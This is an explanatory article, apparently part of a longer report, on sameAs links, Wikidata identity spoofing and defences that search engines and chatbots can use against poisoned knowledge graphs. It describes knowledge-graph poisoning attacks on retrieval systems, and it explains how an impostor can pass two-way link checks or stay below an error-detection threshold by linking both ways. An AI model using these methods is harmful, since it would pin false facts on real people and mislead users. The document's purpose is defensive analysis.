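Clara Whitmoor can't mark a Wikidata item as hers, but her employer, the Harrow Bay Institute, can show on its own website which item describes the institute. It would usually do this with a sameAs link, a machine-readable statement that two pages or records describe the same entity. These links can help software choose the real item over a near-duplicate. But they don't protect the facts on the item, and an impostor can publish one as easily as the institute can.

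### What the markup contains

Harrow Bay would add a few lines like these to the code of its home page, where visitors don't see them:

```html
<script type="application/ld+json">
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "Organization",
  "name": "Harrow Bay Institute",
  "url": "https://harrowbay.example/",
  "sameAs": "https://www.wikidata.org/wiki/Q00000000"
}
</script>
```

| Line | What it does |
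|---|---|
| script | Marks everything up to the closing tag as JSON-LD, a common format for structured data |
| Braces | Enclose the description of one entity |
| @context | Sets the vocabulary, here schema.org, a set of terms that the main search engines recognise |
| @type | Classes the entity as an organisation |
| name | Gives its name |
| url | Gives its own website |
| sameAs | Points to its Wikidata item (the Q-number here is a placeholder) |

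Whitmoor's staff page could carry similar markup, with the type "Person" and a link to her own item.

Schema.org's page on *sameAs* defines the property as the "URL of a reference Web page that unambiguously indicates the item's identity". It gives Wikidata entries, Wikipedia pages and official websites as examples. Google's guide for website owners, *Organization (Organization) structured data*, is less strict and allows any page on another site with more information about the organisation, such as a social media profile.

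A sameAs link should also point to a stable target. Search Engine Roundtable reported that John Mueller of Google advised against linking to identifiers in Google's Knowledge Graph because they can change. A Wikidata Q-number is a better choice because it is permanent.

### A pointer and a logical claim

Databases use another property with almost the same name, owl:sameAs, which makes a much stronger claim. It belongs to the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard for writing logical statements about data. Raad, Pernelle and colleagues (2019), in *The sameAs Problem*, give the example of a link between Barack Obama's record in DBpedia and his Wikidata item, Q76. The link means that both records describe one person, so everything true of one must be true of the other. For any two records a and b:

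a = b → ψ(a) = ψ(b), for every property ψ

Schema.org's sameAs only points to a page that identifies the thing. A developer may merge records because of such a link, but schema.org's definition doesn't require it. An owl:sameAs link means that both records describe the same thing, so anything stated about one also applies to the other. If someone wrongly uses it to link the toxicologist's record in one database to the lobbyist's in another, software that applies this rule will conclude that each woman has both employers.

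Wrong owl:sameAs links have attached real researchers' publications to the wrong people. *Detecting Erroneous Identity Links on the Web Using Network Metrics* (Raad, Beek and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2008 study in which this happened to several publications through links between DBpedia and DBLP, a bibliography of computer science.

### Why a link in both directions is better

Suppose an impostor builds a convincing copy of Harrow Bay's website on another domain and includes the institute's sameAs link. Software that checks only the markup will find two sites that link to the same Wikidata item. Adding an official identifier, such as the institute's LEI, doesn't solve this because the impostor can copy that too.

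No markup can prove its own accuracy. Speaking about web pages generally, Mueller said in 2020 that site owners can't add an element that shows their information is correct, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2020).

A two-way link is harder to fake. Harrow Bay's site names the Wikidata item, and the item's "official website" field names Harrow Bay's site. The impostor controls only the fake site, so the item doesn't point back to it. But Wikidata is open to edits, and a single change to that field reverses the result:

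| Pair | Site names item | Item names site |
|---|---|---|
| Real site, real item | Yes | Yes |
| Fake site, real item | Yes | No |
| Fake site, real item after the edit | Yes | Yes |
| Real site, real item after the edit | Yes | No |
| Fake site, near-duplicate item | Yes | Yes |

After the edit, the impostor's site passes the check and the institute's own site fails it. An attacker can also pass the check without editing the real item, by creating a near-duplicate, entering the fake site as its official website, and linking the site to the new item. A two-way link therefore shows that whoever controls the website and whoever last edited the field agree, and they could be the same person.

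The check is much stronger if the right domain comes from a source other than Wikidata. A journalist who has a Harrow Bay press release with the institute's web address can start from that site and follow its link to the right item. Software that gets the address from Wikidata can't do this, because it would be checking the item against itself.

A link that stops matching can still be a useful warning. If Harrow Bay's site has linked to its item for years and the item suddenly lists a different site, someone should check the edit, although the institute may just have moved to a new domain.

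### How one false link spreads

A system that follows owl:sameAs links can merge far more than two records. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C, even if nobody has compared A with C.

Suppose five databases have a record of the toxicologist, correctly linked together, and four have a record of the lobbyist. The five records form 10 correct pairs and the four form 6. A matching program then links one record from each group because the names are identical. All nine now count as one person, which makes 36 pairs. Of these, 20 are false, because each of the five records has been paired with each of the four:

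false pairs = 5 × 4 = 20

A single wrong link has therefore produced more false pairs than there were correct ones. Deleting it removes all 20 false pairs if the software recomputes the groups, but a service that has saved the merged record will keep the error.

The same thing happened on a larger scale to Barack Obama. In a 2018 study, Raad and colleagues found 440 names that owl:sameAs links had joined into one group. Most referred to Obama himself, but 78 mostly concerned his presidency and administration. Two wrong links connected those 78 to the other 362, so 28,236 pairs of names were treated as identical, most of them presumably wrongly.

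The study used sameAs.cc, a collection of 558.9 million owl:sameAs statements from a 2015 crawl of public databases. These statements link about 180 million names into roughly 49 million groups. The largest group had 177,794 names, including Bolivia, Dublin, Coca-Cola and Albert Einstein. Software that took every link literally would treat all of these as names for one thing, and would infer about 15.8 billion matching pairs from fewer than three million direct links.

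### How many of the links are wrong?

Raad and colleagues' survey gives two earlier estimates of the share of sameAs links that are wrong, 2.8% from 2012 and 20% from 2010. The estimates differ partly because experts judge links differently. In the 2010 study, Halpin and colleagues asked three experts to assess the same 250 links, and the experts accepted 73, 132 and 181 of them as correct. Experts can disagree about whether a person and that person's time in office are the same thing, but they should agree that two women with different jobs aren't the same person.

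The 2018 study offers another estimate. It gave each link an error score from 0 to 1, and judges checked 200 links, 40 from each fifth of the scale. They could decide on 109 and found 12 of those wrong, or 11%. That rate is too high for the collection as a whole, because 73% of all links scored below 0.4, where the judges found no errors. Adjusting for this gives an overall error rate of roughly 4% to 9%. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and the judges couldn't decide on nearly half of it.

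Even a low error rate matters when sameAs links form chains. Many of these links come from matching software rather than people. In a yearly comparison of such tools, 67% to 86% of the matches proposed in 2017 and 2018 were correct.

Statements that two things are different could stop some false merges, but the 2015 crawl contained only about 3,600 of them, or one for every 155,000 owl:sameAs statements. Wikidata's "different from" property has the same purpose.

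These figures describe databases that publish owl:sameAs links, as they were in 2015. They don't measure error rates for the schema.org links on ordinary websites, and neither study traced a false link to a chatbot's answer.

### Can software find the false links?

Researchers have tried several kinds of clue to detect wrong links. In this table, precision is the share of flagged links that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong links that the software flags.

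| Clue | What it might catch | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A link contradicts a "different from" statement | A link between the two Whitmoors, if an editor has marked them as different | 75–90% accuracy, on artificial data |
| The merged record breaks a logical rule | One person with two dates of birth | 85% precision, 40% recall |
| Two records in one database become the same entity | Two Wikidata items merged through an outside catalogue | No measured accuracy |
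| The descriptions don't match | A toxicologist linked to a lobbyist | 86–93% precision, 75–79% recall, on 411 links |
| Two dense groups have few links between them | The single link that joined the five records to the four | 40–73% precision, 93% recall |

Each clue has a limitation. The logical rules found problems in only 280 of 2.8 million groups, because most records contain too little detail to contradict each other. When links merge two records from one database, the links may be right and the database may contain a duplicate. One team found duplicates in 90 of the 100 cases it examined, while another attributed most cases to bad links. Comparing descriptions would probably fail to catch a deliberate near-duplicate, because the attacker writes the description.

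The last method in the table comes from the 2018 study. It needs only the links themselves, so the researchers could run it on the whole collection in 11 hours:

1. Software collects all the names that the links connect into one group.
2. An algorithm called Louvain splits the group into communities, which are clusters with many links inside them and few links to the rest.
3. Each link gets an error score. For a link between a community of m names and one of n names, the score is:

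error = (1 / w) × (1 − W / (2 × m × n))

Here w is 1 if the link runs in one direction and 2 if it runs in both. W is the sum of w over all links between the two communities. A link therefore looks most suspicious when it runs one way and almost no other links connect the communities.

For the link between the toxicologist's five records and the lobbyist's four, w and W are both 1, so the score is 1 − 1/40, or 0.975. If the databases publish the false link in both directions, w and W become 2, and the score falls to ½ × (1 − 2/40), or 0.475.

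Halving the score of two-way links is a serious weakness against an attacker. A two-way link can never score above 0.5, and the researchers recommend a threshold of 0.99 for finding errors, so someone who controls a record at each end can stay below the threshold just by linking both ways. The halving is reasonable for accidental errors, since honest publishers often confirm each other's links. About 68% of the linked pairs in the collection had links in both directions.

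The 0.99 threshold also misses errors in small groups. A single one-way link reaches it only if m × n is at least 50, and for the two Whitmoors the product is 20. The reported recall of 93% comes from a test with 780 false one-way links that the researchers added between names chosen mostly at random, so it is weak evidence of how well the threshold catches deliberate links or errors involving people with only a handful of records.

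The method works best on very large groups. In the largest group, the judges could decide on 17 of the links that scored close to 1, and 15 of those were wrong. Among links with equally high scores from the whole collection, they could decide on 10, and only 4 were wrong. Automatically deleting every high-scoring link would therefore remove many correct ones.

### What Google and Microsoft say about markup

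Google's guide to Organization markup says the markup can help Google "disambiguate your organization in search results". The guide says Google uses industry codes and official identifiers, such as the LEI, for this behind the scenes, but it doesn't say the same about sameAs specifically.

Google has been clearer about authors. In 2021, Search Engine Journal reported that Google could use either a sameAs link or the author's web address to work out which person wrote an article. A magazine that publishes an article by Whitmoor can therefore link her name to her staff page to reduce the risk that Google credits the lobbyist.

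None of this commits Google to using the links in generated answers. Google's current guide to AI features in Search lists "overfocusing on structured data" among the things site owners can stop doing. Google requires no structured data for these features and has no special schema.org markup for them, though it still recommends ordinary markup for its enhanced search results. This advice covers whether a page can appear in an answer, but does not address whether markup helps Google identify the people and organisations on the page.

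Microsoft is more positive. Fabrice Canel, one of its managers, said at a conference in March 2025 that schema markup helps the company's language models understand content, according to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Bing/Copilot use schema for its LLMs*. Microsoft's *Optimizing Your Content for Inclusion in AI Search Answers* (2025) repeats the claim for AI systems generally, and adds that nothing guarantees a page will be selected. Microsoft knows its own systems directly, but it gives no measurements and no details about sameAs.

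In February 2026, Microsoft rewrote its Bing guidelines to cover its Copilot assistant as well as search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026) quotes a warning that breaking the guidelines may make a site less eligible for use in AI answers. According to Search Engine Journal, the new advice is to use clear and consistent names, state facts directly, and keep each page to one topic. Harrow Bay could follow it by writing "Clara Whitmoor, toxicologist at the Harrow Bay Institute" on her page instead of "Dr Whitmoor". A model could then identify her from the visible text, even if it doesn't read the markup.

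### Do chatbots read the markup?

Tests by marketing companies and consultants give mixed results. For *Schema Markup and AI in 2025* (2025), searchVIU built a page about invented sweets, put some of the prices only in hidden markup, and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode for the prices. None found a price that appeared only in JSON-LD.

This is weak evidence for three of the five assistants, because they also missed prices that were visible on the page. Claude missed all of them, and Perplexity and AI Mode, which relied on search indexes instead of opening the page, missed most. The results are clearest for ChatGPT and Gemini, which found every price in the page's visible text but none that were only in the markup. Writesonic, which sells AI marketing tools, found the same when it hid codes around a test page. Of the six assistants it tried, five reported the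 code in the page's title and none reported the one in the JSON-LD.

A February 2026 test had a different result from searchVIU's live test of ChatGPT. The consultant Mark Williams-Cook created a website for a fake T-shirt company and put its address only in JSON-LD. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* (2026), both chatbots later gave the address. The markup was invalid and used made-up terms, so they had probably read it as ordinary text. Williams-Cook waited before asking, so the chatbots may have found the text through a search index, which could explain the different results.

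To use a sameAs link to identify someone, rather than just read it as text, a system would have to open the linked Wikidata item and check that it describes the same entity and, ideally, links back. None of these tests looked at whether systems do this. A chatbot that accepts an address from invalid markup on a fake company's website might accept an impostor's sameAs link just as readily.

These tests also cover only what happens when a chatbot looks for a page's contents. As searchVIU acknowledges, a search engine could use the markup earlier, when it builds its index, and a developer could include it in training data.

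### A large study of citations

The best-designed study of markup and AI answers measured how often pages were cited, not whether identities were protected. *We Tracked 1,885 Pages Adding Schema. AI Citations Barely Moved* (Linehan, 2026) reports an analysis by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. The company first found that pages cited in AI answers were almost three times as likely to have JSON-LD as other pages. But well-maintained sites tend to have both good content and markup, so the content could explain the difference.

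To separate the two, Ahrefs identified 1,885 pages that added JSON-LD between August 2025 and March 2026. It matched them with 4,000 pages that had similar numbers of citations but no JSON-LD, then compared how citations changed in the 30 days before and after. Comparing the groups removes trends that affect both. For example, citations in AI Mode rose by 43% on the pages with new markup, but they rose almost as much on the others.

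| Product | Change attributed to the markup | Ahrefs' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mode | +2.4% | No clear effect |
| ChatGPT | +2.2% | No clear effect |
| AI Overviews | −4.6% | A small but statistically significant fall, with no clear cause |

Citations in AI Overviews fell by about 12 a day per page, on pages that mostly received hundreds. Ahrefs doesn't conclude that the markup caused the fall, since site owners may have changed other things on the same pages.

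The study is good evidence that adding markup to a popular page won't quickly win it more citations. Every page already had at least 100 citations in AI Overviews, so the result may not apply to an obscure institute. Ahrefs also combined all types of markup, including markup for product pages and lists of questions, and didn't report results for sameAs separately.

More importantly, a citation doesn't show that AI Mode identified the right person. It could cite Harrow Bay's staff page and still confuse Whitmoor with the lobbyist, or identify her correctly while citing a newspaper. Even if sameAs links halved the number of such mix-ups, this study wouldn't have detected it.

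In August 2026, *Entity Grounding and the Knowledge Graph* found no study that measured any effect of sameAs links. A fairly simple test would be to find pairs of real namesakes whose websites lack the links, add accurate ones to half of the sites, ask several chatbots about everyone before and after, and count how often each chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person. The test wouldn't require any false information.

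### When are the links worth adding?

Harrow Bay should probably add sameAs links even if chatbots ignore them. Adding them takes a few lines of code, and Google has a documented use for author links. The links could also help other software and Wikidata's volunteers.

The links are most useful against near-duplicate items. A link from Whitmoor's staff page shows anyone who already trusts the institute's domain which item she recognises as hers. If an editor proposes merging or deleting one of the items, the link gives volunteers a reason to examine the other more carefully.

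The links do much less against field edits and false links between real entities. They show which item describes Harrow Bay, but they don't confirm anything written there. If someone records Veldane Chemicals as the institute's parent organisation, the institute's website will still point to the item with the false parent. A reader might trust the item more because of the link. So whoever adds the link should also put the item on their Wikidata watchlist, which lists changes to the items they follow.

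## What can the systems that read a knowledge base do?

Even if patrollers miss a false statement and nobody claims the entity, the company that runs a search engine or chatbot can still check a value before repeating it. Google does some checking, but outsiders can't assess how well it works. In 2020, Danny Sullivan of Google said there were "protections in place" against Wikipedia vandalism but wouldn't describe them, according to Search Engine Roundtable. After the false report of Eminem's death, Google said it expects users to report what its systems miss, according to PhoneArena. Most of the public evidence on such checks therefore comes from proposals and laboratory tests.

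### Waiting before showing a new value

A system could hold back a new value for a set time, then use it only if it is still in the source. Suppose Google had waited 24 hours before showing any new date of death. Someone put the false date for Sam Altman into Wikipedia at 09:47 UTC on 12 August 2026, and a volunteer removed it after about 41 minutes, so it would not have appeared in Google's panel. The second attempt, at 12:39, would have started a new wait, and editors removed that date within minutes.

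The cost is that a true death would also appear a day late. If Altman really had died that morning, the panel would have presented him as alive for a day while every news site reported his death. A one-hour wait would have been enough in his case, but it would miss more of the other false edits:

| Wait | Reversed edits it would catch | Altman's false death | "Nazism" in California | Delay to a true death |
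|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | Shown | Shown | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 68% | Stopped | Shown | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 90% | Stopped | Shown | 1 day |
| 1 week | Over 90% | Stopped | Stopped | 1 week |

The percentages are based on Carlini and colleagues' estimates for Wikipedia and exclude false edits that nobody reversed. A one-day wait would not have kept out the false ideology listed for the California Republican Party, which stayed on Wikipedia for almost a week, according to Inquirer Technology's *Google blames Wikipedia for linking California GOP to Nazism* (2018).

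The best length of time to hold an edit depends on the field. It matters little if a chatbot learns of someone's new job a week late, so an operator could hold changes to affiliations for longer than reports of deaths. A minimum age for new items would keep out near-duplicates that editors delete quickly, but it would also delay honest new items. Operators could also use Wikidata's public risk scores to hold only the suspicious edits. But no practical delay would keep out a false employer that goes unnoticed for months.

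The waiting period shouldn't apply to removals, or a false date that got through would stay in the panel for a day after editors had deleted it. No one seems to have published a test of a waiting period on a live search engine or chatbot.

### Asking for a second source

An operator could end the wait early if a second source confirmed the claim. onyxdigital proposes that any system check at least one independent source before it shows a date of death. News sites would quickly confirm the real death of someone as famous as Altman, so this rule would cause little delay for famous people.

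The same rule would suit accusations of crime, which can do more harm than most other errors when they are false. Google says it may remove unsupported claims that accuse people of "serious malevolent acts", but it doesn't promise to look for a second source before showing such a claim.

The rule would exclude many true affiliations. The toxicologist Clara Whitmoor's employer might be listed only on her staff page at the Harrow Bay Institute. An operator could make an exception for employers' own websites, as long as it doesn't take the web address from the item it is checking.

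An attacker can adapt by planting several sources that agree. According to onyxdigital, DuckDuckGo's false answer about Donald Trump and JD Vance dying of rabies combined a Reddit hoax, a fabricated local news site and a real but unrelated report of a rabies death in Ohio. A program that only counted pages mentioning the story might have counted all three.

Language models can be easy to mislead in this way. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, companies and other entities. The tables in each pair differed in one value, such as a person's nationality, and each named a source. The models couldn't answer from memory, so the test resembles asking about somebody as little known as Whitmoor.

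Most of the 13 models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when two social media users gave the same value in separate tables, all 13 favoured it over the government's value. They did the same when the second table was a repeat from the same user, so repetition had a large effect even without a second source.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. For one small model, further training and an instruction about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%. Naming both social media users above a single table also mostly avoided the problem. Developers could similarly try merging identical claims before a model reads them, though real web pages seldom match word for word. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and had to choose from a fixed set of answers, so today's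 largest chatbots may behave differently.

Accepting only approved sources is safer than counting how many sources agree. In He's experiment on building regulations, an attacker who knew about the defences gained nothing by adapting to them. One defence was a list of approved documents, and a planted passage from outside that list fails however convincing it is. A general search engine can't approve the whole web in advance, but it could keep short lists for particular fields, such as company registers for identifying parent organisations. Including Wikidata would help little, since the attacker can edit it.

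### Checking for contradictions and references

Google's panel for Altman showed a date of death beside "CEO of OpenAI". onyxdigital suggests that systems refuse to show a death next to a current job. This check is easy to run because both values are already in the record. It would also withhold some correct dates of death, since an editor may add the date before marking the person's job as ended. Systems should therefore look for another source when the two values conflict, rather than block the date permanently.

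An attacker can get around the check by ending the job too. The check also wouldn't catch Whitmoor's false job at Veldane Chemicals, because people can have two employers. Comparing whole items might reveal a near-duplicate. Two toxicologists with the same name and date of birth are probably one person with two records, though the comparison doesn't show which record is false.

Some researchers look for contradictions between links. HoG-GRAG, by Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026), splits a question into steps, checks each step for inconsistencies, and removes the entities and links that seem corrupted. It targets attacks like the false link that makes Veldane the parent organisation of Harrow Bay. Another proposal uses each link's date and a confidence score to resolve conflicts before the link enters the graph. Relying on dates is risky because the GragPoison and KEPo attacks both presented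 the false claim as the newer one.

A system could also prefer statements that have references. That would filter out a careless edit that names Veldane without a source, but also true statements that nobody has referenced. The system would have to request an item's full details, because Wikidata's quick lookup for language models leaves references out.

A reference shows only that an editor supplied one. The cited page may not mention Whitmoor, or its author may have copied the error from Wikidata. Checking this requires reading the page. The citation check by He used a second model to do this and refused to answer most poisoned questions. In the main experiment, it never found that a source contradicted an answer, only that the source didn't confirm it, so it couldn't distinguish a false answer from a true one with weak support.

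### Training a model to cope with a corrupted graph

Another approach is to make the model itself harder to mislead. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *DMI-RAG*, trained a model with seven billion parameters using two others:

1. One model makes harmless changes to part of a graph, such as dropping a few links.
2. A second makes damaging but plausible changes, and makes them harder to resist as the main model improves.
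3. The main model learns to prefer the answers that the clean graph supports, and to treat a harmlessly changed graph like the original but a corrupted one differently.

The researchers tested it on Wikidata5M, a research dataset drawn from Wikidata. They corrupted 10%, 20% or 30% of the links by adding, deleting and altering them in equal shares. Their measure is the share of correct answers that a system loses:

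drop = 1 − (exact match on the corrupted graph / exact match on the clean graph)

These are the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, with 30% of the links corrupted:

| Method | Drop | Exact match, clean | Exact match, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.0% | 38.2 | 19.5 |
| RobustRAG | 30.7% | 41.7 | 28.9 |
| ATM | 29.9% | 43.1 | 30.2 |
| DMI-RAG | 13.9% | 46.2 | 39.8 |

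RobustRAG answers from several separate groups of retrieved passages and combines the answers, so that a few bad passages can't determine the final answer. It offers much less protection when an attacker supplies most of the passages. ATM trains a model against an attacker but treats the graph as plain text. With 10% of the links corrupted, performance dropped by 4.2% for DMI-RAG and 12.3% for ATM.

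Training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 A100 processors, or roughly 620 to 830 processor-hours. Answers also took 38% longer. That may be practical for a company with its own model, but a developer who uses a commercial chatbot usually can't retrain it this way.

The results are promising but provide little evidence about spoofing one person's record. Nobody could falsify three in ten of Wikidata's links unnoticed, whereas Zhao and colleagues did serious damage with 20 well-placed triples per question. Fei and colleagues also report only how many answers were right, so it isn't clear how often a wrong answer was the one an attacker wanted. They report that the method held up against attackers who knew it, but describe those tests only briefly. And if Veldane has replaced Harrow Bay as Whitmoor's only recorded employer, there is no true triple for the model to select.

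### Asking which person the user means

When two real people share a name, such as Clara Whitmoor, accurate records don't help if the system picks the wrong person. The simplest solution is to ask the user which one they mean.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether ten models recognise ambiguous questions and ask for clarification. Of the 1,000 questions, 575 were ambiguous, some because of a shared name, as in "Who is Ben Stone?", and others for reasons such as a missing date. Most models recognised many of the ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80%, when asked whether each one was ambiguous. But when they had to answer the same questions, they almost always did so without asking for clarification. The Claude models asked most often, but on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. All the models asked less often when they also had Wikipedia passages to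 read.

The newest of these models was GPT-4.1, and the researchers had told the models to answer directly, which discourages them from asking questions. Newer agents did much better in the tests with two matching reservations, and never went ahead when the search results showed both records. The models in Su and Cardie's study also judged many clear questions to be ambiguous, so a chatbot that asked whenever it suspected ambiguity would often ask needlessly. A better design would have the search software count the matching records and give the model that number.

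*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) trains a small model to ask for clarification. The questions in its human-written examples don't name the entity. For instance, one asks about "the park" when the documents cover several parks. A missing name is probably easier to notice than two people with the same full name.

A clarifying question costs the user one extra step, and it helps with real namesakes much more than with near-duplicates.

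### Showing the record and keeping it current

A system could display the record behind each answer, with the Q-number, the description and the time of the revision it read. If the journalist asked about the toxicologist and saw the description "chemicals lobbyist" under the answer, she would know that the system had picked the wrong woman. The revision time would also show whether the system had used a version from before or after a correction. Displaying the record wouldn't block a false value, though.

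Magnus Pharao Hansen, a researcher who edits Wikipedia, told Poynter in 2018 that people are sceptical when they read Wikipedia itself but may not know when a fact on another platform came from it. A label might restore some of that caution, but many readers would probably ignore it, and a careful attacker would give a near-duplicate entry a convincing description.

The software should add the label itself instead of relying on the model to do it. He recommends that answers about building rules name the document, edition and date they depend on. But on two test questions about which document a value belonged to, the system never named the one that governs it.

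Storing the revision also helps an operator refresh its copies. When someone reverses an edit, the software can fetch the item again and replace any saved answers that used the old version. This works against all three kinds of spoofing, but only after an editor has noticed the problem. The operator must also track every answer, description and vector that used the item. A system called LedgerRAG is described as keeping a similar record, which lists the evidence behind each claim to help decide when to refresh it.

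Google seems to correct its panels when it processes corrections to Wikipedia. After a panel falsely listed Nazism as an ideology of the California Republican Party, Google said the error "would have been fixed systematically once we processed the removal from Wikipedia", according to Engadget's *Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology* (2018).

The panel on Altman stayed wrong for between two and ten hours after the first correction on Wikipedia, if the screenshot that tbreak describes was new when it appeared. The screenshot appeared about two hours after that correction, and the wrong date had gone from the panel by 20:19 UTC, when McNeal's report appeared. Refreshing the panel immediately after the correction would have removed most of that delay.

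A refresh can also bring in a new error, since a vandal can reverse a correct edit. Refreshed values should therefore go through the same checks as any others.
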